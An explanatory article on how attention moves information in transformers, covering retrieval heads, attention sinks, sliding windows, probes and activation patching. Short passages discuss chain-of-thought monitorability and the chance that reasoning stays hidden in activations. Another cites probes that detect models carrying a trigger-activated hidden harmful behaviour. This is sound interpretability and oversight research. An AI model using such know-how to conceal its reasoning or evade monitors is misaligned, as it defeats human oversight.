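# Local and global attention in transformers, and where goals and plans are computed

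## How information moves between positions in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the design, and nearly all current language models use it. These models produce text one token at a time. For each new token, the model makes a forward pass, which is one run through a fixed stack of layers, to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process.

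Most of the computation in a layer happens separately at each position, meaning the place of one token in the text. Only attention carries information from one position to another. An instruction at the start of a long task can therefore affect an action thousands of tokens later only if attention carries information about it forward, in one step or many. Attention can cover the whole text or only the recent part. Finding a model's goals and plans in its internal state requires knowing which parts of the model could have carried them there.

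### One token's path through a layer

The text "Answer in French. What is the capital of Spain" has ten tokens, counting the full stop. "French" is at position 3 and "Spain" is at position 10.

At every position the model keeps a vector, often several thousand numbers long, which starts as a learned code for the token. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream and described it as a communication channel between layers. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps of layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

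$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position *t*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *t* with the key at each position *s* up to and including *t*, and divides by the square root of *d*, the length of the key. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

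$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at *t*. Suppose a head at "Spain", in position 10, gives "French" a scaled score of 3 and the other nine positions a score of 0. "French" gets a weight of 0.69 and each of the others 0.03, so most of what the head writes at "Spain" comes from "French". The queries and keys determine which positions a head copies from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies, and Elhage and colleagues treat these as separate questions.

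The feed-forward part, or MLP, then applies the same transformation to each position separately, so it can rework what attention has brought but cannot bring in information from other positions. Busigin and Pinter (2026) observed this division of labour in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, where they split the word "poor" into the tokens "po" and "or" and fed them to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. An early attention layer carried a weak signal from "po" to the position of "or", and the feed-forward part of the same layer combined it with the local token into something close to the model's usual representation of "poor". They found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested.

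### The KV cache, full attention and sliding windows

A position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values don't change once computed. The model stores them in a KV cache and reuses them for every later token. It fills the cache for the whole prompt in one pass, then adds one entry per layer for each token it generates (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026).

Each entry in the key-value cache is computed from the residual stream at that layer, not directly from the text, so the entry for "Spain" in a late layer can contain information that attention moved there from "French". Later tokens can attend to these entries but cannot change them.

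Storing the keys and values of earlier tokens takes memory. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) puts this cache at about 1 GiB for 2,048 tokens in Llama 2 7B. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives 0.52 MB per token for a model with 405 billion parameters, or 52 GB for a text of 100,000 tokens. This memory use is a large part of the case for shorter-range attention.

In full (or global) attention, every position can read all earlier positions. In sliding-window (or local) attention, it can read only the most recent *W* positions. Sebastian Raschka defines the window so that position *t* may read position *s* only if *t* − *s* is at least 0 and less than *W*. Here *W* includes the current token, though implementations differ on this.

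With *W* = 4, position 10 in the example attends to positions 7 to 10, "the capital of Spain". "French" gets a weight of exactly zero, however well its key matches the query. The window moves with the position, so position 6 attends to positions 3 to 6, which include "French". Over the ten tokens, full attention computes 55 scores and the sliding window 34. The gap widens with length, because the number of scores grows with the square of the text length in full attention but only in proportion to it with a fixed window. A local layer can also drop cache entries older than *W*. Raschka warns against doing this to a model trained with full attention, since it changes the output.

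### Three routes from an early token to a late one

In a **direct read**, a full-attention head at position 10 can give weight to position 3 and copy from it in one step. In principle this works at any distance, and some heads, known as retrieval heads, do much of this copying. A head can copy only what the earlier state contains. The state at position 3, "French", depends only on positions 1 to 3, so it contains nothing about the question that follows.

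Information can also move forward by **relay**, in several steps through the states of intermediate positions. If every layer in the example had a window of four, one layer could copy information from "French" to the full stop at position 4, the next could copy it to position 7, and a third to position 10. Each step takes one layer, and the state at each intermediate position has to retain the information until the next step copies it.

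Models also pass information through intermediate positions when they could attend directly to its source. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b, which has full attention in every layer, short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict how one of them felt about an invitation. Tigges and colleagues then swapped in value vectors from stories with the opposite preferences and measured how much the model's margin between "excited" and "nervous" fell. Swapping the vectors at the words of the preference phrases, but not at their commas, cut the margin by 38%, and swapping them only at the commas cut it by 37%, so the commas held about as much usable information as the words.

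The effect grew with distance. In a version with full stops in place of the commas, the stops mattered 0.29 times as much as the phrases when nothing intervened, and 1.15 times as much after 22 irrelevant tokens. This result comes from one model on a templated task, and 22 tokens is a very short distance for a working agent. It still shows that a model can later read a fact from a different position than the one where the fact appears.

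Busigin and Pinter tracked the layers at which information passes from one token to the next within a word. In words split into five tokens, each intermediate position mattered for only two or three consecutive layers, starting about one layer deeper for each step along the word.

A model can pass information to later positions by writing it down, as when it writes "the user wants French" and reads those words later. Attention alone can't carry information from a late layer back to an early one, because information inside the network only moves up through the layers or forward to later positions. Written text can, because each written token enters the network again at the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, is the only way for information to get from later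 layers to earlier ones. Within one pass, information travels at most as many steps as there are layers, according to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026).

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest possible chain of simple operations, such as additions, between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the chain is at most 11,662 operations long at the maximum text length. A longer computation has to pass through text, where a person or another program can read it. This limit doesn't measure how much hidden reasoning takes place. Korbak and colleagues caution that the written reasoning may look harmless while the part that matters stays in the activations, the network's internal numbers.

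A model rereads a note through attention. Once the note is outside the local window, the model needs a full-attention layer or a relay through intermediate positions to retrieve its information, as it does for any other old text.

### What counts as goal-relevant computation

If a company tells an AI agent at the start of a long job never to delete customer files, four kinds of computation affect whether the agent obeys.

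- Representing the instruction or goal: some internal state differs according to whether the instruction is in the text.
- Forming a plan: a state at one point causes an action several steps later, such as a backup before an edit.
- Recognising the situation: a state separates, say, a safety test from real work.
- Choosing the next action: the computation settles which command comes out now.

A transformer has to finish choosing the next token at the last position, because the output comes from there, but it can represent the instruction elsewhere. That representation can stay in the cache at the instruction's own position until an attention head reads it.

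A model's activations depend only on its input and weights, so a state that predicts a later choice contains nothing that the input did not already determine. *Before the Choice* (2026) argues that the main question about plans is whether the model has already organised that information into something like a choice. A study of planning therefore has to check how well the input alone predicts the choice.

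### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers have four main tools for this work. A probe only reads the state. The other three interfere with it.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Tigges and colleagues trained one on the residual stream at the adjective in short film reviews, to distinguish reviews with words like "incredible" from those with words like "horrible". A linear probe defines a direction in the vector space, and the further a state lies along that direction, the more positive the review.

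**Steering** adds a multiple of such a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. The same researchers had the model continue an enthusiastic review. The more of the negative direction they added, the more negative the continuations became, while staying coherent.

**Head ablation** replaces a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model performs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes how this can understate a head's importance. In a sentence where John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, certain heads copy "Mary" to the end. When researchers remove one of these heads, a backup head takes over part of its job. In one study, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the removed head looked far less important than it was.

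**Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one of the saved activations substituted. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses.

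Putting a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting a state from a broken run into a working one tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can disagree if either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, because restoring one head brings the behaviour back but corrupting one leaves it unchanged.

### Information present and information used

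A successful probe shows that a state contains information, but not that the model uses it. After the last layer, for example, the vector at position 3 can affect only the prediction of token 4, because no attention step remains to copy its information to other positions. Even if a probe could read "answer in French" perfectly from that vector, the vector would have no effect on what the model writes after "Spain".

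Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between what probes could decode and what affected the answer in a small image transformer trained to count objects. In the final layers, probes at the objects' positions decoded the count with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those positions did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but patching one object's state from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The images were simple black shapes on a grid, so the result is weak evidence of how common such mismatches are, but it does show that a position can affect the answer even when a probe does poorly there.

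Language models also show the gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model gave the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activations into thousands of component features and ranked these in two ways: by how closely they aligned with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe did pick up features that affect the answer, but much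 of what it relied on had little effect.

Barez and colleagues note that a model may hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy can leave its behaviour unchanged. A failed intervention therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses the information.

A monitor can use information in a model's activations even if nobody knows what role that information plays in the model. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the text switches on. A simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. However, such a probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the behaviour, and would then fail when one occurs without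 the other.

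## Attention heads that read far back and heads that read nearby

In a full-attention layer, every head can read the whole text, but many heads put nearly all their weight on the most recent positions and the first few tokens. A smaller number retrieve particular words from thousands of tokens back. This division forms during training, unlike the fixed windows that some designers build into whole layers. How a model retrieves an instruction from the start of a long task depends partly on which heads read far back and how many there are.

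### How researchers found retrieval heads

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, an experimenter hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used needles such as a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. They recorded every head's attention weights while the model wrote the answer.

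By their definition, a head copies a token when the position with its largest weight lies inside the needle and holds the very token the model is writing. If *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g<sub>h</sub>* is the set of tokens that head *h* copied, the head's score is

$$\text{copy score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and ten insertion depths for each. Any head with an average of at least 0.1 counted as a retrieval head.

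In models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5), only 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. Later training hardly changed which heads passed. A base model's scores correlated above 0.8 with those of its long-context or chat versions, while scores in models from different families correlated below 0.1.

Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, pushed every model's needle score below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less damage. With the strongest heads masked, models left out details of the needle, and as more were masked, they made up fluent wrong answers, such as a trip to the beach. In Mistral-7B, masking retrieval heads also cut accuracy on questions about recent news articles, by up to 23%.

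Wu and colleagues found that masking retrieval heads made little difference when the same model answered test questions immediately, from what it had learned in training. Masking hurt performance badly when the model reasoned in writing first, because each step had to refer back to the question and to earlier steps. So retrieval heads matter for rereading the model's own reasoning as well as the user's text.

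### Attention sinks and streaming heads

Softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that in Llama-2-7B this weight goes mostly to the first token of the text, in all layers above the second. They named such tokens attention sinks. They argue that the first tokens are the easiest to train as sinks because every later position can see them.

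They then tested the effect of removing the sinks. When Llama-2-13B processed a book of 65,000 tokens with only the latest 1,024 positions in its cache, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 in the cache, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the benefit depends almost entirely on the tokens' position rather than their meaning. Dropping old cache entries from a model trained with full attention does so much harm partly because it also removes the sinks, and the attention they absorbed shifts to tokens that should have received almost none.

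Keeping the sinks restores fluent prediction, but the model still can't read anything that has left the window. The sinks don't supply that information, because the state at the first position contains nothing about later text.

A streaming head is one that needs only the sinks and the recent tokens. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, identified such heads by what happens to the model's output when a head loses access to everything in between. To test all heads together, they gave each one a gate α between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of its output:

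$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{sinks and recent tokens only}$$

All gates start at 1, and training changes only the gates. The loss is the squared difference between the model's final-layer states at the answer tokens and the same states under ordinary full attention, plus 0.05 times the sum of the gates. The second term pushes every gate towards 0, so a gate stays high only if lowering it would change those states enough to outweigh the penalty. In training, the model reads a long text containing ten random passkeys and must repeat them at the end. Ordinary prose would be less useful for finding the heads that read far back, because a model can predict most of its tokens from nearby words.

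Llama-2-7B matched the original model on the needle test with full attention in a quarter of its heads. Llama-3-8B did so with half, on texts of up to about a million tokens. Part of this difference probably arises because Llama-3-8B's heads share keys and values in groups of four and one gate controls each group, so a single retrieval head keeps the other three on full attention. In Mistral-7B, the streaming heads gained very little from attending to more than 16 initial and 64 recent tokens.

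A layer normally contains both streaming and retrieval heads. *ZIGZAGATTENTION* (Liu, Zhang and Song, 2025) made every layer of a long-context Llama-3-8B use only one type, which runs faster. The average score on a set of long-text tasks fell from 39.8 for the original model to 39.5 when each head was assigned a type individually, and to 38.4 when whole layers were.

### Three measures of a head's span

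A more direct way to measure how far back a head reads is to add up the weight it gives to positions outside a local window. Park and Park (2026), in *PRISM*, write this as

$$R_h = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{s=\max(1,\,t-w)}^{t} a_{t,s}$$

where *T* is the length of the text, *w* is the window size and *a<sub>t,s</sub>* is the weight that head *h* at position *t* gives to position *s*. The inner sum is the weight inside the window.

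Suppose a text has 8,000 tokens and the window is 256. At the last position, a head gives 0.35 of its weight to the first token, 0.40 to the window, 0.20 to a ten-token instruction near the start and 0.05 to everything else. The weight outside the window is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. If the other positions look similar, the head's *R<sub>h</sub>* is about 0.60, above the usual cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.3. But more than half of that distant weight falls on the first token, which is a sink. Subtracting the sink's weight leaves 0.25, which is between the two cut-offs.

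If this pattern holds while the model writes out the instruction, the same head has a copy score of zero, because its largest single weight is always on the first token and the instruction's tokens get only 0.02 each on average. Its gate can't be worked out from the weights. Restricting the head to sinks and recent tokens would remove a quarter of what it reads, but the effect on the output depends on the value vectors at the removed positions and on whether other heads supply the same information.

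| Measure | A head counts as long-range if | Share of heads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight outside a window (Park and Park) | over 0.3 of its weight falls outside the last 256 positions | 91% in Qwen2.5-7B, 90% in Qwen3-8B | treats sinks as distant reading |
| Copy score (Wu and colleagues) | it copies at least 10% of the needle's tokens | 3–6% in four model families | misses paraphrase, and any head whose top weight is on a sink |
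| Learned gate (Xiao and colleagues) | limiting it to sinks and recent tokens changes the output | 25% in Llama-2-7B, 50% in Llama-3-8B | the experimenter sets the share, and training covers only passkeys |

The gap between 91% and 5% comes mostly from different definitions. Park and Park fed their models random tokens and measured attention only from the last position. The figures in the table are for texts of 8,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens, the share in Qwen2.5-7B rose to 98%. They attribute the difference from the gate's result to different models and a stricter criterion. The sinks probably explain much of it too, though the experiment did not measure their effect separately.

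Even two tests for copying can pick different heads in the same model, so a list of retrieval heads is specific to the test that produced it. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compared a quick detector, which checks where each head attends just before the answer, with a stricter one that follows attention from each token of the answer. The overlap between the two sets, counted as shared heads divided by all heads in either set, was 47% in OLMo-2-7B and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B.

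### Retrieval that is not literal copying

An agent told never to delete customer files seldom needs to repeat those words. It needs to find the instruction when a deletion comes up, and a head that does this need not copy anything. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by how much weight they give to the relevant passages while the model reads the question:

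$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\;\sum_{s \in D^*} a_{t,s}$$

Here *q* is the set of question tokens, and *D\** is the set of tokens in the passages that contain the answer. The score needs no answer text, and 70 examples from a realistic test of long conversations were enough to find the heads.

Only 8 of the top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by this score were also in the top 32 by copy score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads nearly eliminated needle retrieval, while masking the 32 copying heads reduced it much less. This is surprising because the copy score came from the needle test, which is itself a copying test. Query-focused heads read the relevant passage at the question's positions, before the model writes its answer, and the copying heads may depend on their output. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

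They also used the heads' attention to rank passages for Llama-3.1-8B. The top ten passages included 91.8% of those needed, compared with 85.3% for a similar method that used all heads. So attention from the other heads also helps identify the right passages, but less accurately.

These query-focused heads can still rank the right text highly when the model fails. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B trace a path through a long list of links between nodes, looking up one link at a time. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% at most steps, but the weight they gave it dropped sharply because softmax had far more links to divide it among.

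Ye and colleagues then added weight to the tokens these heads favoured, in every head and at every step. Without any training, this raised scores on two hard long-text benchmarks by up to 25% (relative) at 128,000 tokens. The model already contained the information about which tokens were relevant, but too little of it reached the output. In Qwen3-8B, these heads are in layers 17 to 20 of 36, so roughly the second half of the network can still process the information they retrieve.

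Receiver heads are another kind of long-range head. They concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences of a model's own reasoning, and the copy score isn't designed to find them.

### The active heads change from one token to the next

All these scores are averages over many texts and tokens. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying test to one token at a time. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a long random identifier, which the model could not have seen in training.

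In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied from the needle at each step, with a standard deviation of nearly 8. Over all the steps, 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied from it at least once. The heads active at a given step overlapped only partly with the 20 that retrieve most often, with shared heads making up 35% of the two sets combined. By the same measure, the overlap between active heads at consecutive steps was 28%. Four other models showed the same general pattern, with 6 to 20 heads active at a time.

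Lin and colleagues' measurements suggest that a broad fixed list includes most of the active heads, although they conclude the opposite. When they compared the active heads with the top 50 and the top 100 instead of the top 20, the overlap fell to 21% and 12%. But even if all 13 active heads were always among the top 100, the overlap would be only 13%, because the other 87 heads would count against it. The measured overlap was 12.4%, so on average about 12 of the 13 active heads are in the top 100. Around 8 or 9 are in the top 20. The active heads do change from token to token, but nearly all of the change is within a tenth of the model's heads, and the rest of the 238 are rarely active.

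At each step of the masking test, they ran the model once to find which heads were copying, then masked those heads and ran the step again. Retrieval failed in almost every test. Masking the usual top heads or random heads, in the same average number, caused failures in only some of the tests. The comparison somewhat favours the active heads, because it selects them by the behaviour that masking then disrupts. It also masks more heads at steps where more are copying, while the other two conditions always mask the same number.

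In a second test, as the researchers masked more of the active heads, between 4.5 and 7 of the top 20 began to copy when they otherwise would not have. These heads did not make up for the loss, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero with 20 heads masked.

The pattern held on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts from a text. Lin and colleagues counted attention to the relevant facts, excluding sinks and nearby tokens, which avoids the problem in the worked example above. Masking the heads active at each step again hurt performance the most.

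The practical gain from tracking heads step by step was smaller. In one experiment, the model had access only to passages that five chosen heads pointed to. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% of questions correctly when the five heads were chosen again at each step, and 39.8% when they were fixed. With ten or twenty heads, the advantage shrank to one percentage point or less, and in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better.

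### Whether the model plans its next retrieval

Lin and colleagues also compared the model's final-layer state at one step with the retrieval scores of all heads at the same and later steps. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of numbers that correlate most strongly. The highest correlation was 0.966 at the same step, 0.931 one step later and 0.915 two steps later. They take this as evidence of "an internal planning mechanism".

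The first of these numbers doesn't measure forecasting, because the model computes its final-layer state after all the heads in that step have run, so the state can already contain their output.

The later correlations could arise because neighbouring steps share a context. In the needle test, the model spends most of its answer copying one long identifier. A state from the middle of the identifier predicts copying two steps later because the model is still copying it then. The method reports only the best-matching pattern, which could simply be the contrast between copying and not copying. The final-layer state also determines the next token, which becomes the next step's input and influences which heads respond.

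Two observations support planning. The set of active heads changes a good deal between steps, so the same heads staying active can't explain everything, and the correlations also appeared on HotpotQA, where answers follow no fixed template. But the leading correlation can be high even if only one pattern persists, and neighbouring words in an answer about two facts also share a context.

Attention heads at later positions cannot read this final-layer state, so it can affect retrieval two steps later only through the token the model outputs. A plan that guided later heads in any other way would have to be in earlier layers.

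An experimenter could separate the two explanations by checking whether the state predicts later retrieval better than the text so far or the previous step's scores do. A stronger test would change an earlier-layer state, keep the written tokens the same, and see whether different heads retrieve two steps later. Lin and colleagues report neither test, so the shared context could explain their correlations on its own.

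### Position encoding and head width

A head that reads far back has to match its query to a distant key. Most current open models encode position with RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key. The angle grows with position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on how far apart they are. Each pair rotates at a different speed. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens but complete many full turns over a long text, while slow pairs can still distinguish positions thousands of tokens apart.

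Bayram set the slowest 32 of the 128 numbers to zero in 30 strong retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B. Needle recall fell from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random numbers left it at 98%. Zeroing 16 slow numbers lowered recall to 88.5%, and the same change in other heads of the same layers had no effect. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only 0.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, recall dropped to 31% and perplexity rose 10%, so the slow numbers in that model also matter for predicting ordinary text.

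Designers often slow all the rotations down to extend a model to longer texts. Bayram found no sign that this reduces the number of retrieval heads. Llama 3.1 has 47 and Llama 2 has 42, although Llama 3.1's rotation setting is 50 times larger. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about the setting's effect.

Model designers can divide the same attention parameters into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compares models that differ only in this respect. With 3 billion parameters, a model with 8 heads of width 512 in each full-attention layer scored 50.9 on a set of retrieval tasks, and one with 32 heads of width 128 scored 35.9. Each score comes from a single training run. With 0.6 billion parameters, models with wider heads averaged 41.2 over three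 runs and models with narrower heads averaged 31.3, with considerable spread between runs. Widening only the queries and keys helped, while widening only the values did not, which suggests that finding the right position is the harder part of retrieval.

The two smaller designs each averaged six or seven retrieval heads. That was about 7% of the full-attention heads in the narrow design and about 26% in the wide one. Figures such as "under 5% of heads" therefore depend partly on how finely the designer divided the attention layers into heads.

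Tokui and colleagues also froze all the attention matrices during the training stage that adapts a model to long texts. Models with wide heads still scored 7.4 points higher than before that stage, while models with narrow heads did not improve. So a retrieval head's effectiveness depends partly on the embeddings and feed-forward layers that shape the states it compares.

### How few heads do the long-range work

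In some models, a small set of heads is critical for copying exact words. When Bayram masked the 87 retrieval heads among OLMo-2-7B's 1,024 heads, recall fell from 100% to zero. Masking the 58 retrieval heads among Qwen2.5-7B's 784 left recall at 58%, so that model could still retrieve more than half of the needles using heads that the detector had not flagged. Masking the same number of random heads had no effect in either model.

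Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, found a similar contrast between Llama-3.1-8B, where a few heads have most of the retrieval ability, and Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, where it is more spread out. They trained each model to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads masked. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the average long-text score by 2.3 points for Llama-3.1 and 0.9 for Qwen3, but masking random heads instead worked slightly better for Qwen3. They attribute the weaker gains to the remaining heads compensating for the masked ones, which leaves less difference between the answers to learn from. They masked 40 heads in Llama-3.1 and 79 in Qwen3, but the counts aren't directly comparable because they used a lower cut-off for Qwen3.

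Such compensation can hide a dependence. In Qwen2.5-14B, Bayram zeroed the slow numbers in 30% of the detected retrieval heads and saw almost no effect. When he zeroed them in 50% of the heads, recall was 0.585 lower than when he zeroed the fast numbers instead, and when he zeroed them in all of the heads, it was 0.975 lower.

Masking identifies only the most essential heads, and a model needs more than these to perform normally. Removing about 5% of heads can break retrieval, but the gating experiments kept full attention in 25% to 50% of heads to preserve the model's results. Those experiments selected heads using passkeys, so they are weaker evidence about how a model applies an instruction without repeating it, and the query-focused results suggest that largely different heads do that kind of reading. The evidence that a few heads do the long-range reading is strong for literal copying,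 at least in models like OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1, but much weaker for the use of goals and instructions.

A streaming head can also use information from the start of the text without reading far back, because an earlier layer may already have moved that information into the recent states the head reads.

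## How far information travels through stacked sliding windows

A stack of sliding-window layers can pass information much further than one window by relaying it from layer to layer. The maximum distance is easy to calculate. It is harder to establish how much of the information a model can still use after the relay, and experimental results vary by model and task.

### The maximum reach of a stack

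DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, derive the limit one layer at a time. Before the first layer, the state at a position depends only on the token there, so its reach is 0. In a layer with a window of *W* positions, the oldest position that attention can read is *W* − 1 steps back. The state at that position already has whatever reach the layers below gave it, so each layer adds another *W* − 1:

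$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_\ell = R_{\ell-1} + (W-1), \qquad R_L = L(W-1)$$

With three layers and a window of four tokens, information can travel nine positions, so the state at "Spain" in position 10 can depend on every token back to position 1.

Mistral 7B, an open model, has 32 layers, each with a window of 4,096 tokens, so information can travel at most 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 tokens. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) count a full window for each layer and call the total, about 131,000 tokens, a "theoretical attention span". After eight layers the limit is 32,760 tokens, so no probe on that layer could detect an instruction 40,000 tokens back unless the text in between also reflected the instruction.

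The same exception applies to the whole stack. If an experimenter changed an instruction 200,000 tokens back but kept the latest 131,041 tokens the same, Mistral's next-token probabilities would not change. But in an agent's run, the model generated many of those later tokens, and it may have generated different ones because of the instruction. The distance limit then applies from each generated token rather than from the original instruction.

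### Xiao's argument that depth adds little

The reach is only an upper bound. Guangxuan Xiao argues in *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* (MIT HAN Lab, 2025) that useful influence extends only on the order of *W* positions, however many layers the stack has. Influence here means the share of a position's final state that comes from the token *d* positions back. *LT2* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers several times, restates the argument with its assumptions.

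Xiao assumes that each layer gives every position in the window the same weight, 1/*W*. If we ignore the residual connection, information then moves a random distance between 0 and *W* − 1 in each layer. Over many layers, the total distance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29*W*√*L*. Xiao takes twice that, 0.58*W*√*L*, as the effective range. For Mistral this is about 13,400 tokens, or a tenth of the maximum reach.

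This formula gives only the width of the bell curve. The centre of the curve moves back by half a window per layer, so in Mistral it would lie about 65,500 tokens before the current position. Attention without a residual connection would therefore still carry influence a long way. It would spread that influence over so many tokens that none had a share above roughly 0.00006, so dilution alone reduces detail more than range.

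The residual connection is what keeps the influence close. Xiao models each layer as a weighted average of the state already at a position and what attention brings in:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = \alpha\, h_t^{(\ell-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Attn}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big)_t$$

The share α is the same in every layer, typically between 0.9 and 0.99. To cover a distance *d*, information needs at least *d*/*W* hops through attention, and each hop multiplies what is left by 1 − α. Influence at distance *d* is then at most a constant times (1 − α)<sup>*d*/*W*</sup>. If influence below a cut-off ε no longer counts, the effective range is

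$$D_{\text{eff}} \approx W \cdot \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/(1-\alpha))}$$

With α = 0.95 and a cut-off of 1%, this comes to about 1.5 windows, or 6,300 tokens in Mistral. With α = 0.9, it comes to two windows. The formula does not include the number of layers.

### A toy stack of 32 layers

A small calculation shows how the argument works and where it is loose. Suppose each of 32 layers keeps a share of 0.95 of the existing state and takes 0.05 from the window. A path from an early token to the final state makes a hop in some layers and stays in place in the others. The total weight of all paths with exactly *k* hops is

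$$\binom{32}{k}\; 0.05^{k}\; 0.95^{\,32-k}$$

| Hops | Ways to choose the layers | Total weight | Average distance, in windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 496 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 4 | 35,960 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 8 | 10.5 million | 0.0001 | 4 |

About a third of the influence comes from beyond one window, 7% from beyond two and 0.8% from beyond three. Three windows in Mistral would be about 12,300 tokens, less than a tenth of its maximum reach. Information would have to hop in all 32 layers to use the whole reach, and such paths have a weight of about 10<sup>−42</sup>.

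Xiao's conclusion is therefore roughly right for a stack of this depth, but the claim that depth makes no difference is weaker. A single four-hop path has a weight of only 0.0000015, but four-hop paths matter because there are 35,960 ways to choose the layers. That count grows with the number of layers, while the formula for the effective range treats it as part of a constant. With 128 layers and the same share of 0.95, the average path would make 6.4 hops instead of 1.6, and the average distance would rise from 0.8 windows to 3.2. Depth stops mattering only if each layer's contribution shrinks as the stack gets deeper. That may well happen, since a deeper stack adds more terms to the same residual stream, but it is a further assumption. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites Xiao for the more cautious claim that the effective range grows with depth but more slowly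 than depth itself, as in image networks built from stacked local filters.

The toy stack is an illustration and does not model any trained network. Trained heads need not spread their attention evenly. A head that puts most of its weight on one token passes on that token's information with little dilution, and a head in a later layer can do the same with the state the first head wrote to.

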